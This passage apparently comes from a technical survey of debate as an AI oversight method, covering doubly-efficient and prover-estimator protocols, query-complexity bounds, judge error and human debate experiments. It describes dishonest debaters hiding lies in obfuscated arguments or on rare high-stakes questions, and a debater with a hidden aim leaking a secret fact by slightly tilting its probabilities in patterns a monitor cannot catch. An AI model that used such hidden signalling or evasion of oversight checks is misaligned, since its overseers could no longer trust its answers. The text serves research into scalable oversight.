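Bob can only dispute errors large enough for the judge to measure. Alice could therefore make an error at every step that is too small to dispute, and over a long argument these errors might add up to a false verdict. The theorem rules this out with a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how strongly the result reacts to small changes in its inputs. Write *M* for the plan, *O* for the human answers and *O*′ for some slightly different set of answers. The plan is *K*-Lipschitz if

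|P[*M* says yes with *O*] − P[*M* says yes with *O*′]| < *K* × (the largest change in the probability of any single answer).

A plan that picks one of 100 questions at random and adopts the answer has a *K* of about 1, because the overall probability can't change by more than the individual ones do. A plan that says "yes" only if people answer "yes" to all 100 questions is much more sensitive. If the probability of each "yes" falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability of an overall "yes" falls to 90.5%, a drop 95 times as large. Long chains of reasoning in which every step has to be correct are of this second type.

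The proof contains explicit constants, so one can work out what the protocol would cost in the favourable case of *K* = 1.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision parameter *d* | 150*K*, rounded up | 150 |
| Error at which an honest Bob stops the debate | 1/(2*d*) | 1/300 |
| Error at which the judge rules against Alice | 1/(4*d*) | 1/600 |
| Human answers the judge collects on the disputed step | 192*d*² ln 100 | about 19.9 million |
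| Simulated answers an honest debater collects on every step, in a 100-step debate | 192*d*² ln(100 × 100) | about 39.8 million |

So to settle whether 75% of people would find a flaw in one study, the judge would have to ask almost 20 million people, and Alice would lose if the result fell outside the range from 74.83% to 75.17%. For a 100-step plan, having people answer all 100 questions would take far less effort, and by assumption this gives the right result at least two times in three. The protocol saves human effort in a disputed debate only if the plan contains more than about 20 million questions.

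Tighter mathematics would not help much. The proof requires the judge's estimate to be within 1/1200 of the truth with 98% probability, which by the ordinary sampling formula takes about two million answers for a proportion near one half. The number of answers also grows with the square of *K*, so *K* = 10 would require about two billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check a version of the theorem with different constants, and they advise readers in doubt to trust those constants. The theorem shows that, for a fixed *K*, the number of human answers doesn't increase with the length of the argument, but it shouldn't be read as a procedure to follow.

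The debaters also have to predict human judgments very accurately, and a complete record that people could check has to exist. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that record may be too long to write. A model may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem in relatively few steps, none of which a person could judge directly. If it needs 1,000 such steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check, the full record has a million steps.

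Alice could avoid most of this work by writing down only her 1,000 steps and then expanding the one Bob picks, for a total of 2,000 steps, but this would bring back the obfuscation problem. Bob may not know which of the 1,000 steps is wrong, because he can no longer work out whether a step is true by predicting a person's answer.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. He would give her a related problem, built around a solution that he knows and she doesn't. For example, if her argument depended on knowing the factors of a large number, Bob could multiply two large primes and ask her to recover them. This idea works only in some cases.

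### Prover-estimator debate

The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the step-by-step expansion but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then point to a sub-claim where Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate the flaw, Alice cannot do this reliably.

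Bob says that one step in the false 100-step argument is wrong and that it could equally well be any of them, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice picks a step and says his figure is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is right, Bob was off by 0.01, and she gains 0.01. In the remaining case the step is wrong, Bob was off by 0.99 in the other direction, and she loses 0.99. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. She would have won 99% of debates with the same argument under the old rules.

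The full protocol has several rounds and uses Bob's later estimates to check his earlier ones. Alice first answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". The protocol draws an answer at random using that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers. In each later round, Alice breaks down the current claim, and Bob assigns probabilities to every combination of true and false sub-claims. The protocol then draws one combination at random from these probabilities, which makes the current claim true or false. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's previous probability if she correctly predicted its direction, and loses it otherwise. She then chooses a sub-claim for the next round. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

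An honest Alice can be at a disadvantage here. Suppose all 100 steps are right, but Bob falsely claims that one is wrong and says he doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99% chance of being right, just as he did for the obfuscated argument. Alice knows that every estimate is too low, but she can gain only 0.01 from any single step, even though Bob has denied a true conclusion with complete confidence.

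The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable. A breakdown into sub-claims is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the probability of each sub-claim is off by at most *ε*, the chance of getting the main claim wrong is at most *ρε*. The 100-step chain has *ρ* = 100, because a 1% error on each step can overturn the conclusion with certainty. If the main claim is instead that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so *ρ* = 4 however many studies there are. This definition formalises the robustness that Barnes and Christiano had asked for.

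The rewards grow by a factor of *ρ* from one round to the next, which stops Bob from hiding a large error among many small ones. Suppose *ρ* = 4 and Bob's probability for the main claim is off by 0.4. To keep his next estimates consistent with it, he must be off by at least 0.1 on some sub-claim. Alice picks that sub-claim. Because the stakes are now four times as high, an error of 0.1 reduces his reward as much as an error of 0.4 would have in the previous round. The error eventually reaches the human judge, or Bob corrects it earlier and loses reward for the inconsistency.

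With *d* rounds of this kind, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. A prover who is sometimes dishonest earns at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a tolerance *η*. These rewards are small. For *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the honest prover is guaranteed an average of only 1/256, and *η* has to be well below that to distinguish her reward from a dishonest prover's.

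Bob can reduce *η* by using more computing power, but the amount he needs grows with 1/*η*² and with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. With ten sub-claims, 2^(3*q*) is already more than a billion, and handling 100 at once is infeasible. In practice, Alice would have to split a 100-step argument into a few parts at a time.

The definition of stability is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the paper stated it in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was false. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 version, which instead limits errors in the overall probability of each sub-claim.

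A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, but an honest prover who has only unstable arguments also loses, so the protocol is useful only where stable arguments exist. This would affect most mathematical proofs, because one false line invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use the protocol for fuzzier evidence. It is unknown how many important questions have neither a formal proof nor a robust body of evidence.

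### Average cases and fixed opponents

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average, so a prover may still benefit from lying on a single question. If the conditions of the theorem hold with a margin *ε*, Alice answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly in equilibrium, so a margin of 1% gives more than 95%. The theorem doesn't restrict which questions she gets wrong, and for a safety argument this matters more than the size of the 5%. They could include the few on which a lie would do the most damage, because rare lies hardly change an average.

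Because the equilibrium is of the Stackelberg type, the proof builds a separate, somewhat larger Bob for each Alice. It repeatedly adjusts his estimates until Alice cannot tell them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers, which the debate is supposed to find. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and is not too large, but not that training would find him.

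Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her. The dominant-strategy protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* doesn't need a Bob tailored to each Alice. Researchers have also begun trying to train prover-estimator debaters.

### Winning honestly with another aim

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would cover only whether Alice's answer is right. In the model of Holland and colleagues, a debater with a hidden second aim maximises Φ + *λ*Ψ, where Φ is 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses, Ψ measures her success at the hidden aim, and *λ* is the weight she gives it. Suppose Alice is arguing, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. She can prove this with evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, or with equally good evidence that doesn't. If she wants the judge to blame the maintenance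 crew, she can choose the first without saying anything false.

To measure the effect, they return to doubly-efficient debate and give Alice a hidden yes-or-no fact to pass on. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability she states if the fact is true, and subtracts it if the fact is false. The judge then sees slightly more or fewer "yes" answers over the debate.

A larger tilt passes on more information but increases the risk that Bob will stop the debate. As long as Δ stays below 1/(16*d*), an honest Bob almost never has reason to stop it. For *K* = 1, this limit is 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Within this limit, if the plan would give "yes" with probability 80%, Alice's chance of winning stays between 78.7% and 81.3%. Once the tilt exceeds 1/(2*d*), which is 1/300 for *K* = 1, an honest Bob usually stops her in the first round.

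The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until the judge could work out the whole fact. At a tilt of 1/2400, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps, so the leak in a 100-step debate would be negligible. The precision that makes the protocol so demanding also keeps the leak small, but a practical debate would have to tolerate much larger errors. If Alice could shade her estimates by five percentage points without being challenged, Δ²*T* would reach 1 after 400 steps.

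Precision does not help when several answers are equally correct. Holland and colleagues describe a search in which any marked entry in a list counts as a solution. The searcher can send a message through its choice of entry by looking slightly more often in one half of the list, and every answer it gives is still correct.

A partial remedy, the challenge to a consistent slant, lets Bob stop the debate if Alice's probabilities have been off in one direction, on average, over the last *W* steps. Random errors tend to cancel over those steps, so Bob can detect a constant slant of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more. An Alice who slants her probabilities that much wins with probability at most 1/150, while one who reports without a slant still wins at least 3/5 of the time when she is right. Setting *W* to 256 is enough to catch the largest slant that was safe before.

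Each such challenge requires human answers on every step in the window. If the window is fixed, the leak from a smaller tilt keeps growing as the debate gets longer. The check also measures only the average, so if Alice tilted some answers up and others down in a pattern her intended reader knew, the errors would cancel and Bob would have nothing to challenge.

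## Counting the human judgments needed and allowing for wrong ones

Human answers are the scarce resource in all these protocols. A developer can buy more computing power for the debaters, but training involves a great many debates, and a person can judge only so many questions in a day. In doubly-efficient debate, settling one disputed step could take 20 million human answers. Theorists have therefore tried to work out how few human judgments a debate needs. Most of their results assume that the judgments are right, and in the protocols that need the fewest, a single wrong judgment can decide the debate.

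### How little a judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure a judge's work by the number of bits the judge reads. The question is a function *f* that turns *n* bits of input into a yes or a no. Both debaters see the input. One argues for yes and the other for no, and they take turns writing messages. The judge then reads ℓ bits of the input and the messages, choosing each bit based on those already read, and gives a verdict. The *debate query complexity* of *f*, or DQC(*f*), is the smallest ℓ at which the honest debater can always win. The messages can be any length, because only the bits the judge reads are counted.

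Suppose the garage bill now lists four jobs, and a job is justified if a test showed a fault or if the driver asked for the work. The verdict depends on eight facts, each true or false:

*f* = (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (*x*₃ or *x*₄) and (*x*₅ or *x*₆) and (*x*₇ or *x*₈)

Bob says the bill is wrong and names a job, which takes two bits. Alice uses one bit to pick one of the two possible reasons for that job. The driver reads these three bits and then checks the fact they point to, for a total of four bits. If every job is justified, Alice can pick a true reason whichever job Bob names. If some job is not justified, Bob names it, and both reasons for it are false. Reading three bits would not be enough, because the driver always starts with the same bit, then has two possible places to look, then four. The driver could therefore reach only seven bits, but all eight facts can matter.

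In general, the judge needs to read at most one bit more than the depth of the calculation, which is the longest chain of two-way "and" and "or" operations between a fact and the answer. Here the depth is three. When the chain is long, the judge reads fewer bits if the debaters proceed as in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice writes down the result of every operation and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge then reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs, which take log₂ *s* + 3 bits for *s* operations, or about 23 bits for a million.

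The main theorem comes from applying this method to the judge's own work:

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}

If a debate of polynomial length can settle a problem before a polynomial-time judge, then some debate can settle it before a judge who reads a number of bits that grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can read so little because Alice writes out each step the judge would have taken, and Bob points to a wrong one. The reverse is also true, since a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions in the debate, and the debaters can drop the rest. The "/poly" means that the judge may use notes of polynomial length, prepared in advance for each input length.

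Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20 for an input of a million bits, which is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit. If the judge's original procedure took *n*² steps, the construction in the proof would need about 43 queries. Both numbers are tiny compared with the size of the input, and letting the judge choose at random what to read would save at most about three bits.

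These are bits, though, and most only specify where the judge should look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when the judge has to consult people about their values, or when the debaters have limited computing power. The method also requires Alice to write out the judge's procedure step by step, which nobody can do for a person or a large language model. Because the judge reads so few bits, there are no spare ones for correcting a mistake. A judge who reads each of 23 bits correctly 99% of the time gets all of them right only 79% of the time.

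### Searching for a flaw at random

In the debates above, Bob has to know where the flaw is, but he can't if the argument is obfuscated. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) lets Bob search for the flaw at random, and Alice loses if her argument would give that search too little chance of succeeding.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 12 trials support it, and Alice says that nine do. If she is wrong about the drug, at most six trials support it, so at least three of her nine claims are false. If Bob checks one of the nine at random, he has at least a one-in-three chance of finding a false claim. If Alice had said that only seven trials support the drug, one false claim could be enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in seven.

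*Fractional block sensitivity*, written *ρ*, extends this calculation to any rule for combining sub-claims. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing every label would reverse the conclusion. Each sub-claim *i* gets a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights across all sub-claims is *ρ*. With nine supporting trials out of 12, each of the nine gets a weight of 1/3, so *ρ* = 3. With seven, each gets a weight of 1, so *ρ* = 7. This measure is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

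The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. The labels must lead to her answer under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her labels. If it is above the agreed limit *ρ*, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and Alice breaks that one down in the same way.
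4. After *d* rounds, a person judges the sub-claim they have reached. Alice wins if her label matches the person's answer.

If Alice's first answer is false, each round leads to another false label with probability at least 1/*ρ*, so she loses with probability at least *ρ*^(−*d*). For *ρ* = 3 and *d* = 5, that is 1/243. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to expose a false answer. At a loss rate of 1/243, catching a false answer 95% of the time would take 727 debates, with one human judgment each. By comparison, if every claim splits into 12, the full tree has 248,832 questions at the bottom.

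| *ρ* | *d* | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed to catch it 95% of the time | Fewest queries for any protocol that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 9 | 26 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 in 243 | 727 | 219 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 in 59,049 | about 177,000 | about 53,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 90,000 |

Honesty is a dominant strategy here. When Alice is right and has a stable argument, telling the truth at every step wins against any Bob. When she is wrong, Bob's sampling rule gives him the same minimum chance of winning against any Alice, and he can work it out from the labels in front of him. Because this holds for each question separately, Alice can't save her lies for a few important questions, which she could do in prover-estimator debate.

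But the incentive can be weak. With *ρ* = 3 and *d* = 5, a liar may still win 242 of 243 debates, so training on single debates would have to detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

### Why human judgment can't stay a black box

The last column of the table comes from a lower bound in the same paper. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and all the questions at the bottom are different. Then any protocol that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − *δ* must make at least (1 − 2*δ*)*ρ*^*d* queries. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, cooperates with the judge and sees the whole tree. The queries include Bob's predictions of what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate needs very few human answers, but the debaters still have to work through the whole tree.

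The proof works by changing some answers at the bottom of the tree. For any protocol that makes few queries, there is a set of answers that it rarely queries but that would reverse the conclusion if changed. In this proof, human judgment is a black box, meaning that the protocol can only submit questions and receive answers, and one answer gives no information about another.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* concludes that theorists must relax this assumption to make further progress, because no better set of rules could beat the bound. In classical complexity theory, protocols become much more powerful when they can use the inner workings of the calculation they check. The equivalent for human judgment would be something like reading the code that produces it, which the paper calls implausible. The paper leaves open whether a milder assumption about how people judge would help, or whether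 Bob could exploit the limits of Alice's computing power.

### Checking one AI without an opponent

Debate needs two systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge can sometimes do without the opposing system.

One method works for *ε*-robust calculations, whose result stays the same even if a share *ε* of the human answers is wrong. Alice lists every question in her calculation that needs a human answer, along with the answer. She sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the list, so that she cannot change it later, and a short cryptographic proof that the list leads to her result. The judge picks 2/*ε* entries at random and asks a person those questions. For *ε* = 1%, this is 200 questions, however long the list is. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that the person's answers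 match all 200 entries is about 13%, and checking another 200 would bring it below 2%.

This version is secure only against a prover with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any prover, but it needs more queries when some questions depend on the answers to others. Both versions require the calculation to be fixed and written down beforehand, which rules out tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

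Their other method needs just one query, but it requires the source of answers to be a low-degree polynomial, a formula that uses only low powers of its inputs. Two different such formulas agree at very few points, so checking one random point almost always exposes a false list. Programmers can convert a database into this form, but the random point will usually not correspond to any real question, so a person could not answer it.

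No such method can work for every calculation. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied calculations that consult a random oracle, a source whose answers follow no pattern. They proved that for some calculations of *t* steps, a judge with a single prover cannot check the result using a number of queries that grows more slowly than *t*. This holds even if the judge can question the prover over many rounds and the prover has limited computing power.

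To see why, suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 human answers and every one has to be right. If one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random will miss it 90% of the time. An opponent who can predict the human answers could point to it, as in doubly-efficient debate. So an opponent is most useful when one wrong step can overturn an argument but each step is easy to check. If Bob can't tell which step is wrong, *ρ* is 1,000 and he is no better off than the judge.

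Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require robustness, because human answers contain mistakes. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote among several people. This works only if people make their mistakes independently.

### When the judge makes random mistakes

Much of the theory treats the human answer as right by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for the person making mistakes when carrying out a check. In its example, an AI model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The person picks one of the requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant records and compares the times. A failed check ends the review, and the person accepts the schedule after enough passes.

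Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements, *q* is 19/20. When the person checking is right 95% of the time, a schedule must pass 62 checks in a row to bring the risk of accepting a faulty one below 5%. But a sound schedule must pass the same 62 checks, and the chance that the person judges them all correctly may be only 4%. If the person is right 99.9% of the time, 59 checks are enough, and a sound schedule passes them all at least 94% of the time, provided the model always supplies the right records. Extra checks therefore help only if the person hardly ever makes a mistake.

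Zhang and colleagues used AI models for both roles in their simulations, so they have no estimate of *c* for people. Their guarantee also requires *c* to hold whatever the model has said so far, and it would not if the model found a way of presenting records that regularly led people to misread them.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose each person misjudges 1% of the 1,000 bottom-level questions in an argument. If the errors are random, a majority vote among five people is wrong on only about one question in 100,000. If the errors are systematic, all five people give the same wrong answers to the same ten questions, and asking 50 more people doesn't help. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes people's biases as highly correlated over time and between judges, and lists systematic human error as a major open problem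 for debate.

A dishonest Bob then has ten questions he can exploit. If Alice is right but her conclusion needs all 1,000 answers, he disputes one of the ten and the judge sides with him. A random check would land on one of those questions only 1% of the time, but a Bob who knows the judge's weaknesses can choose one every time. A dishonest Alice can use the same questions by placing her false claims where the judge will accept them.

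The sampling protocol offers some protection against Bob. The weights follow from Alice's labels, so the system could make the draw itself, and Bob would have no say in where the debate goes. The protocol protects less against Alice, who chooses how to break down each claim and could choose sub-claims that people tend to misjudge. The safety argument of Buhl and colleagues assumes reliable human input, and this assumption therefore has to hold for the questions people actually have to judge.

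Wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate damage during training. When a model learns from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels need not cause many more than *k* extra mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues show that learning from debate can be much more sensitive to errors. For any number *D*, they construct a problem on which the debaters make at most *D* mistakes if every verdict is right, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *D*. This happens even when the debaters cooperate, because they never see the right answers and so have little to check a misleading verdict against. Lechner and colleagues also give a learning strategy that keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16*kD*. These are worst-case results, and ordinary training may be less sensitive to wrong verdicts.

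### Letting the critic overrule the judge

In 2025, Irving proposed changing the rules to allow for systematic errors. Bob may mark up to a share *ε* of all questions as ones that people get wrong, and if the debate reaches a marked question, he supplies the answer himself. This lets Bob overrule the judge when Alice relies on a popular misconception.

Bob may also mark questions that people answer correctly, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives whichever questions he picks. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win if and only if such an argument exists. Suppose *ε* is 1% and the argument rests on 1,000 equally likely questions, so Bob can mark up to 10. If her conclusion needs all 1,000 answers, Bob can always defeat it. If it needs more than half of them, she is safe as long as at least 511 support her. As with robust calculations and low sensitivity, tolerating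 errors rules out fragile arguments, including correct ones.

Bob can't write down a rule for every possible question. Instead, the system could use cross-examination, asking a copy of Bob saved at the start of the debate about each question as it comes up. The copy hasn't seen the debate, so it can't mark questions merely because they have become inconvenient. The judge can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy would have to know in advance which of a huge number of questions people get wrong, and nobody has shown how a debater with limited computing power could do that.

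It is also unclear which questions the share *ε* refers to. If it means the questions that people ordinarily face, then 1% of a million is 10,000, enough to fill ten debates of 1,000 questions entirely with misjudged ones, and trained debaters would have reason to look for them. The limit might not restrain Bob either, because all the questions about a particular alternator make up far less than 1% of everything people ask, so he could mark every one of them and win any debate about it. If *ε* instead refers to the questions that trained debaters reach, developers can observe those questions only after training, and they would still have to assume that people misjudge no more than a share *ε* of them.

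Measuring *ε* is hard because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Developers could have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and count how often ordinary judges disagree with them, but this would miss any error the experts share. Developers could also raise *ε* until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. That would show how much error the task can tolerate, but not how often people are wrong.

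UK AISI lists an open problem about whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit people's biases. To do this, the estimator would need a power similar to Bob's, and someone would have to decide how often the estimator may use it.

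## Designing human experiments around a knowledge gap

Theorists can work out what happens if people misjudge 1% of questions, but only experiments can show how often people misjudge a debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge, which lets social scientists study this question without any AI. Interface designers run similar "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the computer, though a debate experiment doesn't need to hide anyone.

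An experiment of this kind should show whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Honest debaters may win only because their opponents are bad at lying. Irving and Askell therefore suggest letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win most often, but they accept that a better liar may still exist.

The OpenAI researchers who ran the physics debates gave up on statistical comparisons, but later researchers made them. Their early experiments found that debate did not help judges, and later ones found that it did. The change may be due as much to how the experiments were designed as to debate itself.

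### Making debaters know more than the judge

To score a judge, experimenters must know the right answer, and the judge must not know it beforehand. Researchers call the usual arrangement sandwiching. As Carro and colleagues describe it, a non-expert works with an AI system that can do the task but may not share people's intentions, and an expert provides the reference answer. In an all-human experiment, people with extra knowledge replace the AI system.

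Irving and Askell add further requirements. The wrong answer must be plausible. A complete argument for the right answer must be too long for the debate, because otherwise the honest debater could just write it down. The judge also needs some facts to check, because if two debaters see a coin land and the judge doesn't, nothing they say about it can help. And "tells", such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to invent a lie, should not reveal which debater is lying, since an AI system might not have them.

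Two pilots showed how hard it is to meet all of these at once. In one, the debaters saw a photo of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater won most of the informal games by pinning the liar down to smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could also win by asking both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is much harder for someone inventing a cat than for someone looking at a real dog. An AI liar might do this easily, so a good result with people might not carry over to AI.

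In the other pilot, experts debated theoretical computer science before laypeople. Even a layperson who was present during the debate misunderstood the question and so sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so they never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions. Expert debates are closer to the real problem, but suitable experts are expensive, and few have practice telling a consistent false story.

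In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) created a knowledge gap more easily, by restricting access to a text. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Debaters read the whole story, while the judge saw little or none of it. Other people had already answered the questions with unlimited reading time, so the experimenters knew the right answers. They paired each one with a wrong answer that readers had found tempting.

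Fiction also keeps the judge's own knowledge out of the experiment. In an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people chatting with an AI model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy would improve accuracy without any skill at checking the model, and it would stop working once the model knew everything its users did.

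### What to compare debate with

If judges reach 80% accuracy after a debate, the debate may have helped a lot, or the questions may have been easy to guess. One baseline is therefore the accuracy of judges who see only the question and the two possible answers. The accuracy of judges who can read the whole text provides an upper limit.

Researchers test whether adding an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser scores 50%. Real advisers are often right more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and told participants that the model was usually right. Participants could have scored 75% by always deferring to it, and the methods tested gave no overall advantage. With an adviser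 that accurate, a judge who scores 70% after watching a debate would do better to trust the adviser, even if debate beats consultancy.

The experiments used a version of *open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is a harder baseline for debate to beat than assigning the adviser an answer, and probably a more relevant one for anyone deciding whether to adopt debate. Assigning the answer is better for studying how judges cope with a wrong adviser, because it produces as many wrong cases as right ones.

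A debate judge hears a case for each answer, which might help even if the debaters never replied to each other. *Double consultancy* separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the replies by giving the judge one consultant for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports this comparison with an AI model as judge. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with a single consultant, 82.2% with one for each answer and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for almost all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones.

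The amount of text should also be the same in debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues gave a lone consultant twice the space of each debater, so that judges could read the same amount per round in both.

### Paying people to lie well and judge carefully

When experimenters assign the sides, as they did in the reading-comprehension studies, the debater with the wrong answer may make little effort. In their one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues paid writers a $0.10 bonus when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and $0.50 when the judge chose a wrong one they had defended. Michael and colleagues recruited 12 members of New York University's debate team.

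Khan, Hughes and colleagues noticed in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If they always did so, judges would reach 100% accuracy and the researchers would learn nothing about debate. The team therefore tuned its debaters to win whether the answer they defended was right or wrong, rather than to make the judge more accurate.

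Judges need a reason to take care and to say how sure they are. Michael and colleagues let the judge ask for more rounds and scored the final verdict with the formula

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued the debate. Ignoring the charge for rounds, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. A judge who is 99% sure scores about −0.01 if right and −6.6 if wrong. Judges can expect the highest score by reporting exactly what they believe, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

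The penalty for extra rounds represents the cost of people's time. If a judge's reported confidence matches how often they are right, their expected score before the penalty is −0.47 at 90% confidence and −0.40 at 92%, so another round is worth the penalty if it is likely to add those two points of confidence. Without a penalty, a judge could keep asking until the debaters had quoted most of the story, and the knowledge gap would disappear. The judges earned an hourly wage and their scores counted only towards a leaderboard, but many of them still stopped too early.

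Experimenters can also choose better judges. Irving and Askell hoped to find "superjudges", analogous to the amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals. They wanted ways to identify these judges without knowing the right answers, which developers will need when they use debate on questions nobody can answer. Khan and colleagues tried this by training 30 people and keeping 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts.

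### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

For the one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three short quotations from the story. The judges were 194 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments.

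On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had misled hurried readers, and careful readers had judged it the best decoy. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments did not raise accuracy further (71.7%).

A lack of data does not explain this. The released arguments cover 1,472 questions, and three workers judged each question, giving about 4,400 judgments per condition. If the judgments were independent, that would be enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points. The time limit does not seem to be the reason either, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. In a survey of 91 workers, nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them, but this made no difference to their accuracy.

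The writers had worked separately and could not point out flaws in each other's arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments to test whether rebuttal would make debate helpful. They also kept only the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment.

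The result was much the same after judges saw the counter-arguments. They were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw the story and quotations but no arguments. The team then changed the bonuses so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. With arguments, 64.7% of the verdicts were right and 13.3% wrong, compared with 66.7% and 13.7% without them. The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under either bonus scheme.

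Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers read the arguments for four of the stories and rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, and most counter-arguments addressed the argument they were answering. But some questions were a poor fit for debate. When a question was about a story's mood, for instance, both answers could be defensible, and the "wrong" one was only less complete.

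### Debate against a single adviser

Michael and colleagues widened the gap by not letting the judge read the story. The judge saw only the debaters' words and the quotations they chose, which the software highlighted as genuine. Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's, then took turns, writing up to 750 characters each per round, of which 250 could be quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Liars often took longer, so the software hid the delay by holding back each round until both debaters had finished.

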